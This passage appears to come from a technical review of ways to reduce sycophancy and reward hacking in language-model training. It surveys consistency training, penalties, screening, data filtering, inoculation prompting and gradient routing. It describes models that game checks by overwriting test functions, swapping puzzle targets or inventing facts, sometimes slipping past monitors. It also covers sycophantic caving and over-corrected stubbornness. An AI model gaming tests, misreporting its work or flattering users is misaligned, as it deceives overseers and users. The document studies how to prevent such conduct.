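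Wei and colleagues did not test whether the repaired models would agree with a user about a correct sum. The models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognize correct sums even without a user's opinion. The results therefore show that the models resisted false claims, but a model that had learned to reject every sum would have scored just as well.

### Consistency training through data or through the loss

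Later work lets the model write its own counter-examples. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a developer records the model's answer $y$ to a plain question $x$, adds a user's suggestion to make a new prompt $x'$, and fine-tunes the model to give $y$ again. BCT is a data-side remedy because it uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss on new examples. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared it with an objective-side version, activation consistency training (ACT). The two losses are

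$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x'),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x')-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the model's internal activity at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ are the parameters before training. ACT needs no answers at all. It pulls the activity on the prompt with the suggestion towards the activity on the plain prompt, using only the tokens that follow the suggestion and appear in both.

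The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and neither lowered accuracy on ordinary questions. The source of the answers also mattered, since fine-tuning on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo generally did worse than BCT on both sycophancy and accuracy.

Because the targets come from the model itself, consistency training cannot correct a model whose plain answers are already bad. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested several versions of the method on models that were already sycophantic, and the models became more sycophantic.

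Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested what happens when the user's suggestion is right. They trained two small models on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions with BCT, ACT, a loss on attention patterns, and a reward for choosing the suggested letter about as often with the suggestion as without it. The reward comes from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions by about as much. On questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion, the drop for correct suggestions was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

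One change to the data and three changes to the objective had the same side effect. This is unsurprising, because a model can satisfy all four by ignoring the suggestion. Gupta and colleagues also tried fixing the data by using the correct answers to choose BCT's targets. This preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions but removed less of the influence of wrong ones.

The severity of this side effect is debatable. The suggestions had the form "I believe the answer is B", with no argument, and pressure independence requires a model to ignore such a remark whether or not B is right. But in practice, a user's unsupported statement is often good evidence, for example when it is about their own job or medical history.

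### When counter-examples make a model stubborn

The two conversations about the sum show how preference data can go wrong. For the accountant, a developer would add a pair in which "It's still 100" beats "You're right, it's 90." If every pair looks like this, the model can fit the data perfectly by learning a spurious feature, refusing to change its answer, without ever adding anything up. The developer also needs pairs from the conversation about carrying, in which "You're right, it's 100" beats "It's still 90." A model that never changes its answer ranks only half the pairs correctly when there are equal numbers of both kinds, but 90 percent when nine pairs in ten come from conversations like the accountant's.

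In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with DPO on four models and four datasets. They trained each model on preference pairs that reward resisting pressure, on pairs that reward accepting evidence, or on both. To apply pressure, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" The evidence was a reference note, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article.

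The table shows the changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. "Caving" means abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and "updating" means correcting a wrong answer after reading the note.

| Training pairs | Caving | Updating from a note | Updating when the user makes the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
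| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training only on resistance reduced the model's acceptance of corrections more than it increased its firmness. Training on both kinds of pair solved the problem in this case, but it did not improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. On arithmetic word problems, for example, it made the same Llama model cave 11.1 points more often. Qwen3-8B, which rarely caved to begin with, caved more on all four datasets after training to resist pressure.

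Models trained against sycophancy also resisted correction in other tests. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) gave models 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 percent of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's method, which uses reinforcement learning on their reasoning, accepted 64.8 to 79.6 percent.

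Stronger models also show this pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 5 adopted a position 78 percent of the time when the user endorsed it and 98 percent when a source described as reliable did. Opus 5 adopted it only 21 percent of the time when the user endorsed it, but only 27 percent when the reliable source did. A benchmark that measured only deference to users would rank Opus 5 far ahead.

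*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the size of the trade-off depends partly on how much a model may write before answering, because a model with room to reason can use even a challenge that contains no argument as a prompt to check its work. Gupta and colleagues had their models reply with a single letter, so their figures may not hold for models that reason first.

### Penalizing agreement in the reward

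The objective-side remedy is a penalty on sycophantic answers. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on the internal activity of a reward model and used

$$\hat r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

where $s$ is the probe's score, positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others. They set $\lambda$ so that, across 32 answers about the same poem, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward. The probe needed only about 400 labelled examples and classified new ones with 94 percent accuracy.

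To test the penalty, Papadatos and Freedman asked a model for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, generated up to 32 answers to each request, and kept the answer with the highest reward. With the reward model UltraRM, choosing from more answers made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely under the original reward and less closely when the penalty was added. A smaller reward model, Starling-RM, already reduced sycophancy without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. They only selected among answers, so the experiment does not show what a policy would learn if it trained against the probe for thousands of steps.

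How well this penalty works depends on the probe's training data. A probe trained only on questions of opinion, where agreeing always counted as sycophantic, scored any agreement as sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions about film reviews with known answers, and labelled a reply sycophantic only if the user and the model were both wrong.

Shapira and colleagues build the same condition into the formula. Their corrected reward is

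$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,A(x,y)\,F(x)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user, $F$ is 1 if the user's belief is false, and both are otherwise 0. They also derive the smallest penalty that stops preference training from increasing sycophancy. With $m_1$ and $m_0$ again standing for the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting answers, it is

$$\lambda^*=\max\Big\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

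A penalty of $\lambda$ multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, and $\lambda^*$ is the value that makes the two averages equal. In the earlier example, where agreement earned one extra point and $\beta$ was 1, $\lambda^*$ is 1, and the model's rate of agreement stays at 30 percent instead of rising to 54. Because this minimal penalty only prevents the increase, it leaves in place any sycophancy from earlier stages. Computing $\lambda^*$ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using one value for all prompts with false beliefs. They have not tested the penalty in training.

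The condition $F(x)$ matters, as the two sums show. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for agreeing with the user and 0.5 for being correct:

| User's message | Model's reply | Original reward | Penalty of 1 on all agreement | Penalty of 2 on all agreement | Penalty of 2 only if the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm an accountant, and it's 90" | Accepts 90 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "I'm an accountant, and it's 90" | Keeps 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
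| "You should have carried a 2" | Accepts 100 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| "You should have carried a 2" | Keeps 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original reward favours giving in to the accountant. A penalty of 2 on all agreement fixes that, but it also makes the reward higher for keeping a wrong answer than for accepting a valid correction. A penalty of 1 happens to work in both conversations, although it shrinks the reward for accepting the correction from 1.5 to 0.5. In general, if agreement is worth $a$ points and correctness $q$, a penalty on all agreement has to lie between $a-q$ and $a+q$. When the reward model cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, $q$ is zero and no such penalty works in both conversations.

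The conditional penalty avoids this problem, but it requires someone to know that the user is wrong. That is easy to check for arithmetic, but for most claims the developer needs a way to detect user errors as well as agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimizing against a noisy agreement detector risks exploiting its errors.

### Opposed evidence and a reward in five parts

Mohsin and colleagues have a language model write evidence for and against an opinion on each of 800 questions. On universal basic income, for example, the supporting evidence is a Finnish trial in which recipients kept working, and the opposing evidence is a study that found a drop in labour supply. A user, presented as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate, then asserts that basic income is a good idea. The user asserts the same opinion with either set of evidence, so agreeing is right when the evidence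 supports the opinion and wrong when it opposes it.

The reward compares each answer $y$ with $b$, the answer that the model gave to the same evidence without pressure. A small language model estimates the probability $e(b,y)$ that $b$ implies $y$ and the probability $k(b,y)$ that they contradict each other. For factual questions the reward is

$$R=w_1\,e(b,y)+w_2\,e(b,y)+w_3\,[1-k(b,y)]+w_4\,O\,[e(b,y)-k(b,y)]-w_5\,[H(y)+e(o,y)]$$

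Here $O$ is 1 if the evidence opposes the user and 0 otherwise, $H$ is 1 if the answer hedges, and $o$ is the user's opinion. The $w_1$ term stands for factual correctness, $w_2$ for following the evidence, $w_3$ for resisting pressure and $w_4$ for taking the position that opposing evidence supports. The $w_5$ term penalizes hedging and agreement. For matters of opinion, $w_1$ moves to the term for resisting pressure.

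The correctness and evidence-following terms have the same formula, so on factual questions they act as one term with a larger weight. The $w_5$ term penalizes agreement crudely, since it applies even when the evidence supports the user. This does little harm if the other terms outweigh it, because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt.

Training began with fine-tuning on answers given without pressure. On factual questions under the strongest pressure, this step alone lowered the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that kept their stance from 95.3 to 80.9 percent. GRPO with the new reward then raised the share to 97.1 percent. Averaged over seven models and all levels of pressure, the full method raised stance consistency from 96.1 to 97.2 percent on factual questions and from 94.2 to 96.6 percent on opinions. These gains are small because the models rarely changed their stance even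 before training.

The results on following evidence are harder to interpret. The paper's appendix defines both measures differently from the main text, and one takes negative values, which the main text's definition does not allow. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the data and how much from the reward. The initial fine-tuning used an ordinary loss on both kinds of evidence, but its prompts contained no pressure. Mohsin and colleagues report no run with an ordinary loss on the prompts with pressure.

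### Advice with no right answer

Much sycophancy concerns personal conflicts, where no answer key exists. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model's judgments of what the people involved would accept. If a user asks whether to let an AI write their conference reviews, a frozen copy of the model picks out three people with a stake in the matter, such as researchers who submitted papers. The model being trained writes ten answers, some from these people's perspectives. The frozen copy then judges whether each person, including the user, would find each answer acceptable. Each training pair contains a preferred answer that everyone would accept and another that at least one person would reject.

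This is mainly a data-side remedy, but the loss also changes. For each pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

DPO only widens the gap between the two answers, while the added term directly raises the probability of the preferred one. In tuning runs with Qwen3-8B on general advice questions, the share of explicit side-taking answers that endorsed the user's action fell from 80.2 percent at $\alpha = 0$ to 57.3 percent at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 33.2 percent at $\alpha = 0.8$. The rate for human advisers was 52.7 percent.

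The new pairs therefore did little on these questions until the loss changed too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also built pairs in which the preferred answer took the same side as a human adviser. The model learned to rank these training pairs perfectly, yet on new questions it endorsed users 89.4 percent of the time, up from 82.6 percent before training. With these pairs, adding the $\alpha$ term gave no improvement over plain DPO.

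The full method reduced the average gap between four models' endorsement rates and the human rate from 17.8 to 8.0 points. Endorsement of statements of intent to cause harm fell from 34.4 to 3.4 percent. On Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong, the share of answers that sided with the writer fell from 75.0 to 34.1 percent.

This training over-corrected too. The trained Qwen model more often blamed Reddit users whom other readers had cleared. Its endorsement rate on advice questions also kept falling with each round of training, from 83.4 to 70.1 to 45.0 percent, so a developer has to know when to stop. Training a model to be neutral does not solve the problem. A version trained to avoid taking sides told a user who admitted to cheating on his girlfriend that his feelings were valid, and did not address the cheating.

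### Forms of sycophancy absent from training

Wei and colleagues' training data contained no mathematics, so the incorrect sums tested transfer, and the larger models passed. The evidence on opinions is less clear. Papadatos and Freedman interpret the same results as showing improvement on survey questions about language research, whose format the training template copied, but not on questions about philosophy or politics. Their own probe gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on political questions absent from its training data. This shows that the probe transfers, but not that a policy trained with it would.

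Gupta and colleagues tested their four consistency methods on five new kinds of misleading cue, such as wrong worked examples. Every method worked less well on the new cues than on the trained one. The reward-based method transferred best on both models, though on Gemma much of its lead came from a tendency to answer D. On Llama, BCT had almost no effect on the new cues. Even the trained cue, a suggestion at the start of the prompt, regained most of its influence when it was moved to the end. There, ACT and the attention loss reduced the models' tendency to follow it by less than a tenth.

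Mohsin and colleagues report the broadest transfer. They trained on claims of authority and tested on SycophancyEval, a benchmark with other kinds of pressure. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 points in all five models tested, for example from 71.5 to 55.0 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Caving to "Are you sure?" fell by up to 4 points from rates that were already low. A user's emotional investment in an opinion swayed the trained model slightly more than the original. On ELEPHANT, the benchmark of advice requests, excessive validation and indirectness fell by 11 to 18 points, but the models were no better at challenging a doubtful premise or telling users they had behaved badly.

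Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do address that last behaviour, but they trained a separate model on each of their four datasets and tested it on new prompts of the same kind. Their preference pairs built with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 also reduced sycophancy in the 32-billion-parameter version.

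## Repairing reward hacking by dropping samples or penalizing them

Cheating on tests is often easier to detect than flattery, because a program that overwrites its tests has to contain the code that does it. A developer can use a monitor to flag these answers and either drop them (screening) or lower their reward (a penalty). Experiments can compare the two methods directly.

Take the group of four programs again, in which one solves the task, one overwrites the tests and two fail. The table shows each program's advantage in GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation:

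| Program | Original reward | No remedy | Cheat screened out | Cheat's reward set to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +1 |
| Cheat | 1 | +0.50 | no effect | −1 |
| Failure | 0 | −0.50 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Failure | 0 | −0.50 | −0.33 | 0 |

Screening stops training from reinforcing the cheat. It makes cheating less likely only indirectly, because the policy's probabilities sum to 1 and the correct program takes a larger share. With a reward of −1 for the cheat, training pushes the cheat's probability down as hard as it pushes the correct program's probability up.

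Suppose the group contains one cheat and three failures. If screening removes the cheat, the three failures have equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. Setting the cheat's reward to 0 has the same result. A reward of −1 gives the cheat an advantage of −0.75 and each failure +0.25. A penalty therefore discourages cheating in a group with no correct answer only if it gives cheating a lower reward than failing.

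Real monitors also make mistakes. Let $h$ be the extra reward for passing the tests and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. Suppose the monitor flags a share $c$ of cheats and a share $f$ of honest attempts, and a share $p$ of honest attempts pass. Compared with an unflagged failure, the average rewards are

$$\text{cheating: } h-c\lambda,\qquad \text{trying honestly: } p\,h-f\lambda$$

Cheating has a lower expected reward than trying when $\lambda(c-f)>(1-p)h$. A large enough penalty can therefore make up for missed cheats, as long as the monitor flags cheats more often than honest work. Screening can't do this, because a missed cheat keeps the top reward and never has a negative advantage. But screening does less harm when the monitor flags a correct program by mistake, because it loses one good example, whereas a penalty trains the policy against correct work.

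### Two rounds of experiments on coding problems

Wong and colleagues have compared the two remedies twice, using the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. A program earns a reward of 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer. If the model defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one.

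In the first round, in 2025, the untrained model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09 percent of its answers. The model found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, and after 200 steps it cheated on 79 percent of the test problems. In another 14 percent of its answers, it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

The team then trained models with each remedy, using three random seeds. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced cheating to about 0 percent, and screening reduced it to 0.9 percent. Both remedies also produced models that were slightly better at programming than models trained in an environment without the loophole.

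The 0.9 percent is surprising because no successful cheat contributed to an update. The researchers attribute it to related behaviour that screening leaves in the training data. In the screening runs, attempts to overwrite the tests persisted and grew. One likely reason is that a program that solved the problem and also overwrote the tests did not count as a cheat, so it kept its full reward. Under a penalty, overwriting also appeared in programs with low rewards, and those low rewards would have discouraged overwriting in general.

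The differences were larger with imperfect monitors. At equal monitor accuracy, policies trained with screening had a solve rate 2.3 percentage points higher than those trained with penalties. But cheating rose above 20 percent in four screening runs and only one penalty run.

The penalty run failed with a simulated monitor that was right 90 percent of the time. A flagged cheat kept the 0.5 points for formatting and a missed one earned 3.5, so cheating earned an average of 0.8 points, while failing earned 0.5. The team calculated that raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would lower the average for cheating to −0.10, but it would also increase the penalty for false alarms.

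In some of the failed screening runs, the monitor eventually flagged more than half of all answers. This left few answers in each update, so the cheats it had missed gained influence. With a language model as the monitor, two of the three screening runs ended in cheating. The same monitor worked much better as a penalty, because it caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of cheats despite many false alarms.

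The second round, in 2026, used ten seeds, 400 steps, and monitors less specific to the loophole. The standard probe was trained on general examples of deception and caught only about half of the cheats in a test before training. At that detection rate, a penalty of 3 leaves an average reward of about 2 points for cheating, compared with 0.5 for failing. Most runs with this penalty ended in cheating. A probe trained on examples of the loophole suppressed cheating, as a similar probe had in the first round.

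Wong and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. Small penalties, and monitors that flagged few answers, did not reduce cheating. Larger penalties reduced it, but when the team doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40 percent of runs ended with policies that wrote almost only incorrect programs.

Optimizing a policy against a monitor can also make the monitor less reliable, so the team now recommends screening when the monitor is a probe. Some runs with screening still ended in cheating, however, and they found no benefit from screening when the monitor was a language model.

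They tested this advice in two other environments, along with more sensitive monitors, easier training problems and stronger language-model judges. In medical chat, where the reward gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, both the probe and the judge cut sycophancy by more than 22 points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In the other task, writing short biographies, the reward gave too much weight to detail, so the policy invented facts. There the improved judge penalty cut the cheating rate by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9, and screening did slightly worse than a penalty.

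The evidence favours a penalty when the goal is to stop a known cheat and the monitor catches most cases. Screening is safer when false alarms are common or when the developer needs the probe to stay accurate for later use.

### When honest work rarely pays

The penalty a developer needs in the inequality above depends on $p$, the share of honest attempts that succeed. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns 1.25 points on average when the policy solves 35 percent of the problems and faces the 90-percent monitor with a penalty of 3. At the model's initial 20 percent, the same calculation gives 0.8 points, the same as cheating earned.

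Choosing easier problems is another data-side remedy because it raises $p$, and it needs no monitor. When Wong and colleagues replaced the hard training problems with an easier set, on which the model began at 49 percent, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100 to 60 percent.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed the same effect within single runs. They let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, rewrite the test function for LeetCode problems. At first the models rewrote the tests with checks that their own programs failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that could not fail. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer, returned to cheating. Cheating also returned sooner when the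 researchers limited how many correct answers could count in each update.

### Penalizing a general tendency to take shortcuts

Wu and Tang's remedy, advantage modification, needs no labelled examples of cheating. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In each pair, one sentence describes gaming a measure, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other describes doing the job properly. They then computed a "shortcut direction" by averaging the difference in the model's internal activity between the two sentences across 60 of the pairs.

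During training, each answer gets a score $z$, which is how far its activity along this direction lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. Wu and Tang write that they read this activity at the last token of the prompt. That would give every answer to a prompt the same score, so they presumably mean the end of the answer. They tried two penalties on answers with a positive $z$:

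$$r'=r-\alpha z\qquad\text{and}\qquad r'=r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward, $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. GRPO then computes the advantages from the changed rewards. The table compares both versions, with $\alpha=2$, to other remedies. "Cheating" is the percentage of answers that cheated on new problems when the model could rewrite the tests, and "solved" is the percentage of correct answers when it could not.

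| Remedy | Phi-4-mini cheating | Phi-4-mini solved | Llama cheating | Llama solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Removing the shortcut direction while the model writes | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Advantage modification, subtracting | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Advantage modification, multiplying | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

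The multiplying version worked best, though substantial cheating remained. It recovered most of the skill that Phi-4-mini and Llama had lost, compared with their solve rates of 15.2 and 6.8 percent when trained without the loophole. It also reduced cheating from 75.2 to 16.0 percent in the larger Qwen3-8B.

Wu and Tang attribute the advantage of multiplying to its effect on answers with high rewards, which include the successful cheats. The formulas suggest a more specific reason. When $z$ is positive, $\sigma(z)$ is above one half, so with $\alpha=2$ the multiplier is negative and a successful cheat gets less reward than an ordinary failure. With $\alpha=1$ the multiplier stays positive, and many cheats still get more reward than failures. Phi-4-mini's cheating rate was 84.0 percent at $\alpha=1$ and 24.9 percent at $\alpha=2$.

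The subtracting version weakens as cheating spreads, because $z$ compares each answer with its own group. Suppose all cheating answers have the same score and all other answers share a lower one. If a quarter of the group cheats, each cheating answer has a $z$ of 1.73 and loses about 3.5 points, which is its whole reward. If three quarters cheat, $z$ falls to 0.58 and each cheating answer keeps 2.3 of its 3.5 points.

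The relative score can also penalize honest answers. In a group with no cheats, about half of the answers still have a positive $z$, and multiplying with $\alpha=2$ removes or reverses their rewards. Yet in an environment without the loophole, Phi-4-mini trained this way solved 15.0 percent of problems, almost the same as with ordinary training. The score was probably only weakly related to correctness there, so the penalty mostly added noise.

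Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared removing a flaw from the reward with penalizing it. They worked with policies that had already learned to exploit a reward model. They used each policy's answers to reconstruct the reward it seemed to follow, split that reward into features, and used known examples of hacking to find the suspicious ones. Retraining without those features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 10.8 percent. Counting the features against an answer again worked somewhat better, cutting these refusals to 8.2 percent. Refusals of harmful requests stayed at about 91 percent in both cases.

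### Filtering the data before reinforcement learning

A developer can also act earlier if the tendency to cheat comes from fine-tuning data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a number puzzle. The model has to combine, for example, the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each once, to reach 57. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, while the true reward is 1 only if the solution solves the original puzzle.

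The researchers collected about 16,000 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept those that passed the returned test. This filter used the proxy reward, so it also kept answers in which o4-mini had cheated, usually because it could not find a solution. These made up about 1.2 percent of the 15,599 remaining answers.

Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, several of the others began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, though they hardly cheated at the start. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B eventually cheated on more than 96 percent of puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The fine-tuning data also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, changed the puzzle instead.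 In the example above, it replaced the target of 57 with 175, a number it could reach.

Filtering out only some of the cheating answers may not be enough to stop a model from cheating. Khalifa and colleagues built datasets of 2,000 answers in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheating answers. With 5 percent, Qwen2.5-3B's cheating levelled off at about 19 percent, compared with roughly 45 to 52 percent at the higher shares. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, a lower share only delayed the cheating, which reached about 80 percent in every case.

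They then compared remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing every cheat from the fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning and gave the highest true reward of any method, about 0.78. Penalties during reinforcement learning were the next best remedy, bringing cheating below 20 percent and letting the true reward keep improving.

These penalties were mild. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a failure 0 and a cheat $1-p_c$, where the penalty $p_c$ was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so a cheat always earned a higher reward than a failure. The penalties could still discourage cheating because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean. With the largest penalty, a cheat earns 0.25, which is below the mean once more than a quarter of the group solves the puzzle honestly. On the LeetCode problems, where the models rarely succeeded, the same penalty would have had much less effect.

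The penalties also reduced cheating on other programming tests. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the share of passing answers that relied on cheating fell from 0.38 without a penalty to 0.15 with the largest penalty. On LeetCode problems, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. Khalifa and colleagues don't report these figures for the filter.

The methods also differ in what they require a developer to know about the true reward:

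| Remedy | What the developer has to check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the fine-tuning data | Whether each answer is really correct | Once, before training |
| Penalty or screening | Whether each answer tampers with the test or the puzzle | Throughout reinforcement learning |
| Training on the true reward | Whether each answer is really correct | Throughout reinforcement learning |

Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering when it is feasible to check the data once, and a penalty otherwise. In their environment, every cheat involves editing something the model should leave alone, so a program can find them all by comparing the files before and after. This makes a penalty unusually easy to apply. Many other cheats, such as inventing a fact in a biography, don't involve an edit that a program could find this way.

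Filtering also can't help when a policy discovers a loophole by itself. Two of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* found one without any cheating examples, as did Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode problems. Developers who filter the fine-tuning data therefore still need a monitor during reinforcement learning.

### Asking for the cheat during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the cheats in the data and adds an instruction to cheat, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". The developer removes the instruction after training.

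*Inoculation Prompting* tested this on four kinds of flawed fine-tuning data. In one experiment, every training program hard-coded the answer to the visible test. With two of the four instructions tried, Qwen2-7B still wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning, probably because the flawed examples taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions. The method also worked for restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambience predicted a high rating, for mathematics dialogues in which the user was always right, and for rude but persuasive Reddit replies.

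Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In the mathematics dialogues, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. The paper recommends trying candidate instructions on the model before training and choosing whichever most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour. Across the settings where this test worked, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it later protected against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The test failed for Qwen2-7B on the programming task because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, and none of the candidates made it cheat.

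The developer has to be able to describe the behaviour, but does not have to find which examples contain it. Adding the instruction to clean data did not significantly reduce task performance. However, the protection may weaken with longer training, and two of six models became more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to.

Those experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, where the answers are fixed. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own answers, so an instruction to cheat also changes the answers it trains on. In *Countdown-Code*, policies given the instruction cheated almost 100 percent of the time during training and almost never once the instruction was removed. But the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered, possibly because the policy had few attempts without cheating to learn from. As future work, *Inoculation Prompting* proposes generating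 answers from the ordinary prompt and adding the instruction only for the update.

Forbidding the cheat worked less well. When Khalifa and colleagues told the policy not to modify the tests, cheating fell quickly, but the stricter of the two warnings reduced the true reward to zero.

Inoculation gave less encouraging results on the LeetCode problems. In Wong and colleagues' first round of experiments, it left some runs with little cheating and others with almost as much as runs with no remedy. The instruction that best prevented cheating also reduced coding skill the most. Anthropic has had more success with the technique in its own training, though its aim there was to stop cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour.

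The unwanted behaviour can also return with a different prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Earlier work found that this instruction reduced harmful answers in standard tests, but these models still gave such answers under several other system prompts, including harmless ones. So a developer who uses inoculation should test the model with many prompts as well as the ordinary one.

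### Confining the cheat to removable parameters

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep the flagged answers and their rewards but control which parameters learn from them. They add two sets of new neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete later. Ordinary answers update both sets, while flagged answers update only the second. This is a form of screening for the neurons that remain, but the policy still learns to cheat, in a part of the network that the developer can remove.

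They tested this on the number puzzle with Qwen3-8B and a monitor that could detect only one kind of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. A penalty eliminated that kind, but the policy learned to remove the rule that it must use each number once, and did this in about 26 percent of its answers. The monitor flagged no cheating. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In a version where only half of the prompts allowed cheating, it did as well as routing.

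With no remedy, the model cheated in most of its answers. With routing, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero after the team deleted the second set of neurons, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before reinforcement learning. Adding and deleting the neurons without using the monitor gave the same skill at the puzzle and lowered cheating to about 22 percent, so the routing itself only removed the rest of the cheating. The method also requires a second set of problems that the model can't cheat on, in this case LeetCode problems with no loophole, so that the remaining neurons learn to work alone.

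Ward and colleagues also applied routing to supervised fine-tuning, where the alternative is to filter the data. They trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents, some of which cheated, and used a monitor that missed some of the cheating. The resulting model never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

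## Testing whether a repair carries over

Most results so far come from tests that resemble the training in which the developer made the repair. When researchers write that a repair "generalizes", they can mean any of four things, and a repair can generalize in one of these senses but not another.

| Test | What the developer does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| New domain | Measures the same flaw on tasks that the repair did not cover | The flaw is about as common as in an unrepaired model |
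| Different flaw | Looks for other ways to earn the same reward | The targeted flaw becomes rarer, but another grows and the answers get no better |
| Longer optimization | Trains for many more steps against the repaired signal | The reward keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls |
| Later training stage | Puts the repaired model through the rest of its training | The flaw returns to the level of a model that had the same later training without the repair |

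Each test needs an unrepaired model as a control, put through the same training and measurements. It also needs a measure of useful work, because a model could avoid flattery and cheating by refusing every request. A repair can pass one test and fail another. For example, a length penalty may pass the new-domain test by shortening answers on every topic, but fail the test for a different flaw because the policy can still raise its score through flattery.

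### The same flaw in a new domain

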